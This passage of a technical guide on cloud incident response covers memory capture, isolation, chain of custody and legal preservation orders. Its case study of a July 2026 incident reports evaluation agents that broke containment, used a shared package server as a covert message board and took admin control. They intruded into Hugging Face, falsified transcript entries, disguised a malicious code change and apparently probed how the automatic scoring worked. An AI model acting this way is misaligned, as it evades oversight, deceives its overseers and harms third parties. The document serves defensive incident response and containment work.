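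| Copy the local disks | 10:20–13:45 | 10:20–13:45 | 10:19–13:44 |
| **Upload stops** | **10:03** | **10:20** | **10:01** |
| **Weights sent** | **22.5 GB** | **150 GB** | **7.5 GB** |

Isolating first delays the start of the memory capture by two minutes but ends the upload 17 minutes sooner. That 17-minute difference grows if the capture is slower. At 4 gigabits per second, copying memory takes 1 hour 13 minutes, so capturing first would let the upload continue until 11:18. By then the agent would have sent 585 GB, or 85% of the weights.

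Freezing first gives the best result, but it requires a provider that can freeze the guest and read its memory. Amazon offers neither, so this column describes what another provider might do with a similar machine. That provider would have to read the local disks from the host, or resume the guest in quarantine so that someone could copy them.

#### What a customer can do instead

A customer can get part of the benefit by pausing the suspect programs from inside the guest. In the example, the responder would request the snapshots, log in and pause the agent by 10:03, isolate the machine by 10:05, and then capture memory. The upload would stop at the same time as under the isolate-first policy, and the agent couldn't react to losing the network because it would already be paused.

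Pausing suspect programs before isolating the instance works only if the kernel is trustworthy and the responder finds every one of them, since a missed program could restart the agent. Isolating first is safer if logging in might take longer than expected. The responder also shouldn't pause a model this way if its GPU memory needs copying.

### How much harm would justify losing the memory

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile if it is likely to be worth more than the harm done in the meantime. The break-even point is:

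harm per minute = (value of the memory × improvement in the chance of capturing it) ÷ extra minutes of harm

Suppose a usable memory capture is worth $1 million to the victim, perhaps because it would identify other compromised machines. Suppose also that the chance of getting one is 90% if the responder captures first and 80% if they isolate first. Termination leaves no chance, and takes effect at 10:01. These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the choice:

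| Choice | Extra minutes of harm | Improvement in the chance of a capture | Break-even harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture before isolating, instead of isolating first | 17 | 10 percentage points | About $5,900 |
| The same, with a 4-gigabit link | 75 | 10 percentage points | About $1,300 |
| Isolate and then capture, instead of terminating immediately | 2 | 80 percentage points | $400,000 |
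| Capture and then terminate because isolation won't work, instead of terminating immediately | 18 | 90 percentage points | $50,000 |

If the attack costs $10,000 a minute, the responder should isolate the instance before capturing evidence. Terminating it immediately would be a mistake while isolation is possible, because that would prevent about $20,000 of harm but give up evidence with an expected value of $800,000. If isolation doesn't work, capturing memory is still worthwhile at $10,000 a minute but not at $60,000.

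The value of the evidence and the chance of capturing it successfully are both hard to estimate during an emergency. But the calculation is useful before an incident, when a company can choose rough thresholds for each type of machine. A company that has never tested its capture tool on a large server should assume a low chance of success, which weakens the case for delaying containment.

Harm also may not grow steadily. Part of a set of weights may be of little use to a thief, so most of the damage might occur when the upload finishes at about 11:32. A 1 GB adapter would take only eight seconds to send, so the theft would be over before anyone could respond. Responders shouldn't delay containing an attack on a hospital to make a calculation.

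### A decision table

Besides damage and evidence, the NIST criteria that AWS lists include how effective the containment is (partial or full) and how long it has to last. Effectiveness often determines whether a responder has time to collect evidence. In the table, confidence in the isolation is high only if the responder has checked from outside the guest that the instance is isolated.

| Harm in progress | Confidence in the isolation | Is memory encrypted against the provider? | Is important evidence only in this machine's memory? | What to do |
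|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | High | No, or the owner cooperates | Yes | Capture memory within a fixed time limit, then isolate. Isolate immediately if harm begins |
| Little | High | Either | No | Isolate, copy the disks, then stop the instance |
| Serious | High | No, or the owner cooperates | Yes | Isolate, leaving a path for the capture tool, then capture memory. Pause suspect programs first if that causes no delay |
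| Serious | High | Yes, and the owner is hostile or absent | Yes | The provider isolates and freezes the guest, then keeps the server powered |
| Serious | Low | Either | Yes | The provider freezes the guest. If it can't, stop or terminate the instance once the harm outweighs the evidence |
| Serious | Low | Either | No | Stop or terminate immediately |
| Danger to life, or rapid spread to other systems | Low, and nobody can freeze the guest quickly | Either | Either | Stop or terminate immediately |

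Amazon customers have to capture memory from inside the guest anyway, so they should usually use the "no, or the owner cooperates" entry in the encryption column.

Evidence that exists only in the machine's memory can include disk encryption keys and the only current copy of a model's weights, which may need a separate GPU capture. Files that exist only on a local disk also need to be copied before anyone stops the machine. If the agent's transcript is already in a log outside the machine and the weights are in storage, the evidence in memory may be much less valuable.

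#### Stopping instead of terminating

When a responder must shut an instance down, stopping it is usually better than terminating it, because stopping keeps the boot disk. The responder should first remove the instance from any scaling group.

Terminating the instance makes more sense than stopping it if the stop command fails or if an intruder in the customer's account could restart it. Even then, responders usually have a few seconds to request snapshots and change the setting that deletes the boot disk. If sending those commands would delay stopping a dangerous attack, another responder can send them at the same time.

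Even if isolation has only partly worked, the responder should leave it in place rather than restore the old network settings while the guest shuts down.

#### Incidents involving many machines

When an incident affects many similar machines, the responder needs to capture memory from only some of them. CISA suggests taking disk images and memory captures from a sample of affected devices if no initial mitigation seems possible. For a fleet of AI servers, a sensible sample would include the first machine to show suspicious activity, any that behaved differently from the rest, and any with unique weights or credentials. The responder could copy any important local files from the others and then stop them right away.

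All the machines have to be isolated at the same time. CISA warns that intruders may watch for signs of a response and try to spread or launch ransomware if they discover one. It recommends coordinating by telephone or another channel the intruder can't monitor. The same applies to a group of AI agents that can message one another.

Automated capture needs a limit because copying memory after every alert would use too much storage. An attacker could use up that limit by triggering false alerts. In a simulation with recorded security data, Srinivasan and Paramadilok found that a flood of alerts left enough capacity to capture only 1.5% of genuine incidents in one dataset. Giving each user identity its own limit raised this to 66.7%, but the benefit shrank when the flood came from many identities.

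#### Deciding before the alert

A cloud customer should decide in advance who can authorise isolation. Amazon's playbook recommends an approval process that considers the effect on the business, which is reasonable for a machine that handles orders. But if approval takes an hour, the agent in the example can send another 450 GB. For an isolated test server with no customers, the responder on duty should be able to disconnect it without asking anyone.

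The time limit for capture-first should be enforced automatically. If the capture hasn't finished after, say, ten minutes, a control-plane workflow can isolate the machine while the capture continues through the permitted path. Srinivasan and Paramadilok recommend a similar limit on how long a kill may wait, enforced locally so it still works if the main coordinating service fails.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

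In August 2026, OpenAI published a deadline for responding to dangerous behaviour by its own models. The previous month, agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Automated monitors at OpenAI examine models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

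The rule is right to pause the agent when there is uncertainty. But in the 30 minutes the teams have to investigate, an agent could send 225 GB at one gigabit per second. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something, so in a slow case the agent could have an hour and send 450 GB. The 30 minutes for investigation should be a maximum, and responders can already end an experiment sooner. They could also cut its network access at the start and use the time to decide whether to restore it.

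A pause would preserve the memory of the agent's processes if OpenAI froze them, but not if it stopped the underlying instance. Capturing the memory of a machine like the p5.48xlarge would take about 29 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, so responders who want a capture should start preparing when they are paged rather than wait for the deadline to expire.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would terminate evaluations automatically if the paged staff don't respond within "a short period of time". This would stop an agent from continuing an attack all night if someone missed a call. However, automatic termination could destroy more evidence than staff would by pausing the activity.

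Ending an evaluation should preserve anything already stored outside it, such as:

- the agent's transcript and tool calls, if the evaluation system records them as they happen
- the original weight files
- network and control-plane logs

Termination would probably erase the memory of any programs the agent had started, along with their open connections and any credentials held only in memory. Temporary files could also disappear if the system deletes the agent's container. This loss may be acceptable for a routine test with complete logs, but if the agent has escaped its test environment, the lost evidence might have shown which other systems it reached. Termination also wouldn't stop programs the agent had already installed elsewhere.

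OpenAI's account of the July response describes terminating containers, rebuilding compromised servers, and preserving files and model weights, but doesn't mention capturing memory. OpenAI is also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or evaluation type. One command could then end a widespread attack quickly, but could also erase the memory of every affected container.

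An automatic system could do better by following this order:

1. Freeze the agent's container and cut its network access.
2. Save a checkpoint of the container and copy it to separate storage.
3. Keep the container frozen for a fixed period so that staff can respond.
4. Terminate it when that period ends, or immediately if the freeze or isolation fails.

The CUSTOS results suggest that saving a small container this way would delay termination by only a second or two. An agent that has taken control of the host could interfere with the freeze and the checkpoint, so the system that checks them and orders the termination should run on a separate machine.

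## Keeping and examining the copies

A copy is useful as evidence only if an investigator can show where it came from and that nobody has changed it since. The record used to show this, called the chain of custody, lists everyone who has held the copy, from the responder who made it to the analyst who examines it. Customers can keep this record for anything they copied through the control plane or from inside the guest. A provider that copied disks or memory from the host needs to keep the same record, in an account that its ordinary operations staff can't change.

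### From the instance to the forensic account

1. Calculate a hash of each copy as soon as it exists. Providers don't normally supply one for a whole snapshot, so the responder has to make a disk from the snapshot, attach it to a clean machine and hash the disk there.
2. Move the copy to the forensic account and encrypt it with a key that belongs to that account.
3. Lock the copy so that nobody can delete it before a set date.
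4. Log every access to the copy, and send the logs to an account that the analysts can't edit.
5. Make a duplicate and examine only the duplicate.

Amazon offers two kinds of lock for disk snapshots and files in S3. Users with a special permission can remove a governance lock, but nobody can remove a compliance lock, not even the account's root user. A compliance lock mistakenly set to ten years on a two-terabyte memory file means ten years of storage bills, so it is sensible to start with governance mode and switch once someone has checked the dates. Microsoft and Google have similar locks for stored files.

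A lock on the copy doesn't protect its encryption key. Amazon waits at least seven days before deleting a key, so an alert on deletion requests gives the forensic team time to cancel them.

The customer also has to turn on logging for reads of individual S3 files. CloudTrail doesn't record these reads by default, and an investigator can't reconstruct them afterwards.

Duplicates matter because mounting a disk can change it. Linux may replay a file system's journal even when an analyst mounts the disk read-only. On the common ext4 file system, the `noload` mount option prevents this.

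The custody record for the p5.48xlarge's memory might state that a named responder started AVML at 10:05 UTC and that it finished at 10:20. It would also give the tool's version, the exact command, the destination disk, the hash, and when a second named person moved the file. Any process the responder paused or setting they changed in the guest also belongs in the record, since an analyst could otherwise blame the intruder for it.

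### What a hash proves

SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The chance that a different file has the same hash by accident is about:

1 ÷ 2^256 ≈ 1 in 10^77

The older MD5 and SHA-1 hashes are not good choices for evidence that an opponent may challenge, because people have constructed different files that share the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. Nobody has found a way to do this for SHA-256.

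If a file's hash in March matches its hash from the day of the incident, the file hasn't changed in between, but it may have been inaccurate to begin with. Suppose an agent edits its log at 10:05, the responder requests a snapshot at 10:10, and someone hashes the copy at 11:00. Every later hash check will succeed even though the log is false. The same is true of a memory capture if the guest's kernel gave the capture tool false data.

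A hash doesn't show who made the copy or when. If the hash is stored in the same folder as the copy, anyone who can replace the copy can replace the hash too. The responder should send the hashes to a separate system, preferably with a digital signature and a timestamp from an outside service.

An analyst can check a disk copy by making another disk from the same snapshot, but can't check a memory capture this way. A running guest's memory changes constantly, so two captures a minute apart will have different hashes even if both are sound. The memory file therefore needs to be hashed soon after the capture, before several people have handled it.

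Speed can be a problem for large files. At 1.5 gigabytes per second, which is realistic for one modern processor core, hashing the example machine's memory takes:

2,199 GB ÷ 1.5 GB per second = 1,466 seconds, or about 24 minutes

Hashing the file in 1 GiB pieces lets several cores share the work. If a storage fault makes a check fail, that casts doubt on only one of the 2,048 pieces rather than the whole capture.

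### Memory images that can run again

A file from AVML or LiME contains memory but not the state of the processors and devices, so an examiner cannot simply resume the machine from it. Other copies are designed to be resumed, including suspended instances, hibernated boot disks, CRIU checkpoints and hypervisor snapshots that save the processor state.

Restoring a copy that includes the instance's memory resumes the suspect program where it stopped. An agent that was uploading weights will try to continue, with the same instructions and whatever credentials it had loaded. The program may also reconnect to other agents or to an intruder's server, which would alert the intruder to the investigation.

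Most questions don't require running anything, because an analyst can read the image as a file. If the investigation really does need the program to run, these precautions reduce the risk:

- Revoke every credential found in the image first, including those for outside services.
- Restore a duplicate in a separate account, on a machine with no role and no route to the internet. Block the name server and metadata service too.
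- Keep the program paused after restoring it. CRIU has `--leave-stopped` for this, and QEMU has `-S`.
- Use a dedicated physical machine if the program has already escaped from a guest or container.
- Delete the restored machine afterwards, but keep the untouched original.

The program's actions after restoration are evidence of how it behaves under those new conditions, not a record of what it did during the incident.

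Attaching a copy of the suspect disk to a clean machine as a second drive lets an analyst read it without starting any programs on it. Booting from the copy could launch programs that the intruder installed to survive a restart.

Even an image that can't run may hold passwords and private messages unrelated to the incident, so the forensic account should restrict read access to memory files more tightly than to ordinary logs.

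### Saved weights

Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the owner can't recall them. An evidence store could become the easiest place to steal a model from, especially if the production system has strong protections and the forensic account was set up in a hurry.

The simplest precaution is to keep fewer copies. If hashes are enough, the responder shouldn't save the weights at all. Otherwise, the weights should be stored separately from the other evidence, encrypted with a key that two people have to release together, and unreachable from the internet.

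A limit on outbound traffic also helps. A thief could copy an 810 GB model in 1 hour 48 minutes at one gigabit per second, but would need 18 hours at 100 megabits per second, which gives someone a reasonable chance of noticing.

Weight files can carry an attack on the analyst, because some older formats for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can run code when a program loads them. The analyst should inspect such files on an isolated machine and convert them to a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, while keeping the original so its hash can still be checked.

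After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the main model to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It reported that all workloads using that family of models had been shut down by July 23, but on July 29 it found another saved version still in use. Before deleting or moving weights, a company needs an inventory of every copy and every program that has one loaded.

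Locking weights away limits the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the intrusion, relied on transcripts, and the main model couldn't be questioned because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was defensible in the first weeks, but a better long-term arrangement would let approved investigators test the model on an isolated machine without being able to remove the weights from it.

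### A provider's legal footing for keeping a customer's data

Permission to keep a customer's data, read it or hand it to the police doesn't imply permission to do the other two. The provider can get permission to keep the data most quickly through its contract, which should allow it to copy a suspect instance without notice and hold the copies after the account closes. The contract should also specify whether staff may examine the contents.

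Without such terms, a hostile customer can ask for deletion. European data protection law generally requires a provider that handles personal data for a customer to delete or return it when the service ends, unless the law requires the provider to keep it. A government preservation order can create that requirement.

#### United States

Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), a government body can ask a communications or remote computing provider to preserve evidence while the government seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider must then take "all necessary steps to preserve records and other evidence in its possession" (GovInfo) for 90 days, and the government can renew the request for another 90. A company that has been attacked can't make this request itself, so it needs to contact law enforcement early.

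The request only preserves the data, and the government normally needs further legal process to obtain a customer's files. Federal law also restricts voluntary disclosure of the contents of customers' communications by providers that serve the public. The law allows disclosure in some cases, including with consent and in emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury.

A separate provision of the U.S. Code, *Backup preservation*, allows a subpoena or court order under a related section to require the provider to copy the contents of a customer's communications within two business days, without notifying the customer beforehand.

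The ACLU's *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* objects that investigators use preservation requests to have providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of accounts just in case, and often take much longer than 90 days to return with a warrant. The ACLU accepts that the US Constitution can permit seizure without a warrant if investigators have probable cause and someone is likely to destroy the evidence before they can get a warrant. A quarantined machine whose programs are deleting files would fit that exception far better than a dormant email account.

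#### European Union

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 18, 2026, in every member state except Denmark. It lets authorities in one country send orders directly to a provider's representative in another. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that providers offering services in the EU must designate a representative or establishment to receive these orders. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* says the rules cover certain cloud services that store or process users' data.

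A European Preservation Order requires the provider to preserve data immediately. Baker McKenzie (2026) gives the duration as "at least 60 days", while McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* gives it as up to 60 days with a possible 30-day extension. These descriptions differ mostly in emphasis, because the duty continues if the authority confirms in time that it has asked for the data itself. A provider should therefore check before deleting anything after day 60.

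The authority needs a European Production Order to obtain the data. The provider then has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today* reports penalties of up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover for ignoring an order. Enforcement may be uneven for now. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other member states on the day the Regulation took effect.

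| | US preservation request | EU preservation order |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | A government body | A judicial authority in a participating country |
| How long it lasts | 90 days, renewable for another 90 | 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and longer if a request for production follows |
| What it covers | Records and other evidence in the provider's possession | Data already stored when the order arrives |
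| What the authority needs to obtain the contents | Further legal process | A production order or similar request |

Memory is a difficult case under Bird & Bird's entry on stored data. A memory file that the provider has already saved is stored data, but the memory of a running guest may not be. The American wording leaves similar doubt, particularly when the provider can't read the guest's memory. A provider that wants memory preserved should therefore freeze or copy the guest under its own contract terms rather than wait for an order.

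Technical deadlines can also run out before legal ones. Google, for example, lets an instance stay suspended for only 60 days, which is too short for a 90-day American request or an extended European order, so someone has to copy the memory before the 60 days are up.

### The July 2026 intrusion as a test of preservation

The intrusion into Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the agents in containers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. But the agents could reach an internal server called Artifactory, which supplied software packages, and they used it to leave each other messages.

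#### June 27 to July 8

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

That was a mistake even at the time, because agents had already crossed a boundary and pausing a test would have harmed no customers. Freezing a few containers would also have preserved their memory while someone worked out what the agents were doing. Instead the activity continued until July 4, when it overloaded Artifactory and made the server unavailable.

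On July 5, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This was good practice for disk evidence, but it is unclear from the published account whether anyone captured the server's memory before it went offline.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, adds that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages. This is compatible with preserving the storage if OpenAI copied it before deleting the messages from the working system, but neither account gives the order.

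OpenAI put a rebuilt server online on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board using a different feature of the server. Responders had identified the earlier message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it or grasp its significance at the time. Preserving the storage couldn't prevent a repeat when the people who decided to resume the tests didn't have the most important finding from it.

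#### Reconstructing the attack

Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and that Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. The agents worked partly from a sandbox outside OpenAI and Hugging Face. The sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal and ran code for anyone on the internet. Modal says its platform was not compromised.

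While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators matched the logs to shell commands and records from Hugging Face's platform, and recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents had encrypted many of their files, but investigators deciphered most of them. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the agents had often left the encryption keys behind.

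These logs were the most valuable evidence Hugging Face had, and they came from a machine it neither owned nor rented. The summary doesn't explain how Hugging Face got access to them or with whose permission, and Modal's statement doesn't mention them. When evidence is on a machine like this, it is more reliable to ask the provider to preserve it immediately, and to involve law enforcement if the provider won't cooperate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

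Detailed logs can also show that an agent held back from causing damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agents ran every destructive cloud command with the `DryRun` option on, so the cloud only simulated the result. If a log had recorded the command names without their options, the same activity would have looked much worse.

The agents' motive wasn't clear from their actions alone. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* points out that the target of an attack sees only what happens on its own systems, while the agent's operator has the fuller record.

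OpenAI discovered its own role through preserved files. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside storage account the agents had used. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. If OpenAI had deleted the files to clean up the account, it might have taken longer to find the connection.

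Leftover files can also help a later intruder. On July 19, agents running a different model found a signing key and related code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders should copy such files into the forensic account, then remove them from the live system.

#### How far the saved records can be trusted

METR also studied a copy of one part of Artifactory's storage, which held about 20 million files and directories. Around 1.2 million of them belonged to the message board, and METR reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files from these. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the server. METR found no successful deletions in the transcripts it examined and thought significant tampering unlikely, but couldn't rule it out. A hash taken on July 20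 wouldn't reveal tampering that happened before then.

Many transcripts also lacked small pieces of activity, often because a container had been reset, and they gave no times for individual actions. More than 7% contained falsified entries, where an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, an investigator should check important transcript entries against network or platform records.

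Agents also produced misleading evidence, apparently without trying to. They scattered code from the security test across Hugging Face's machines, and responders couldn't reliably tell it from real rootkits, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. In a SANS article, someone who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident argues that rebuilding from known-good images is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary.

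Rebuilding the doubtful machines is the right way to get back to work safely, but it isn't a reason to skip the copies. A memory capture from a sample of those machines might have shown whether the suspicious code was running or only stored on disk, and the rebuild could have started as soon as the capture finished.

| Evidence | What it contributed | What OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosure leave out |
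|---|---|---|
| Disks and stored files | The agents' messages, and the credentials that linked the two investigations | Whether anyone hashed the copies, and whether Hugging Face copied its disks before rebuilding |
| Logs and transcripts | The sequence of actions, and the models' stated reasoning | How either company controlled access to the records |
| Main memory | No reported contribution | Whether anyone captured it |
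| Weights | Saved, but not available to METR for testing | Whether OpenAI recorded hashes before moving them |

#### Using AI to examine the evidence

Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used AI models to build the timeline. It first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A response team should choose and test a model it can run on its own servers before an incident.

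METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis and spent about $400,000 worth of free API credits in six days. The model missed a large amount of data in one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its output also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

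GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, so it is an awkward choice for investigating it. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A second reading by an unrelated model would reduce the risk of missing one, and a person should still compare each important finding with the original record. The analysis model should have no network access or credentials, because a transcript can contain text that an AI model may follow as instructions.

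### When to release or delete a quarantined instance

A compromised instance should rarely go back into service. It is usually safer to build a replacement from a clean image and restore only the data that someone has checked. In either case, these conditions should hold before the workload starts again:

1. Investigators can explain how the incident happened, and the people approving the restart have read their findings.
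2. Someone has closed the route the intruder or agent used, along with similar routes through the same shared service.
3. Every credential the instance could reach has been replaced, and attempts to use the old ones fail.
4. Responders have removed leftover tools, keys and messages from shared storage after copying them.
5. The workload has run for a trial period with tighter network rules and closer monitoring, and the original behaviour hasn't returned.
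6. A named person has approved the restart and can reverse it immediately.

OpenAI's restart on July 7 failed the first of these tests and probably the second. OpenAI had fixed the known weakness in Artifactory, but agents could still write to a shared place on the new server and possibly use it to get out. After July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and stopped research containers from using Artifactory. It now approves models for use one workload at a time and restricts their network access.

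For a false alarm, the customer can restore the original network settings once logs from outside the guest support the innocent explanation.

Deleting the instance needs a different set of checks, because nobody can reverse it:

1. Each disk copy opens on a clean machine, using the forensic account's own key.
2. Analysis software can read the memory file and list its processes, or someone has recorded the decision to do without memory.
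3. Any needed files from local disks and any unique weights from the GPUs are in separate storage, with matching hashes.
4. No preservation request, court order, contract or likely lawsuit requires the original machine.
5. Other affected companies have had a chance to ask for evidence.

The last check takes time. OpenAI connected its investigation to Hugging Face's a week after the intrusion had ended, so a policy of deleting quarantined machines after 24 hours would have deleted them too soon. Keeping the copies costs much less than keeping a GPU server running, and a customer who has passed the first three checks can usually stop the server while the remaining checks are pending. The exception is a frozen confidential VM, which the provider should keep frozen until the owner helps, the legal hold ends, or a named person decides that the evidence no longer justifies the cost.

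The copies also need a deletion date. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability and legal discovery among the unresolved questions raised by autonomous agents, so lawyers should approve the date. On that date, the custodian should delete the originals, the duplicates and any restored machines, destroy the keys that protected only those copies, and keep the custody record.
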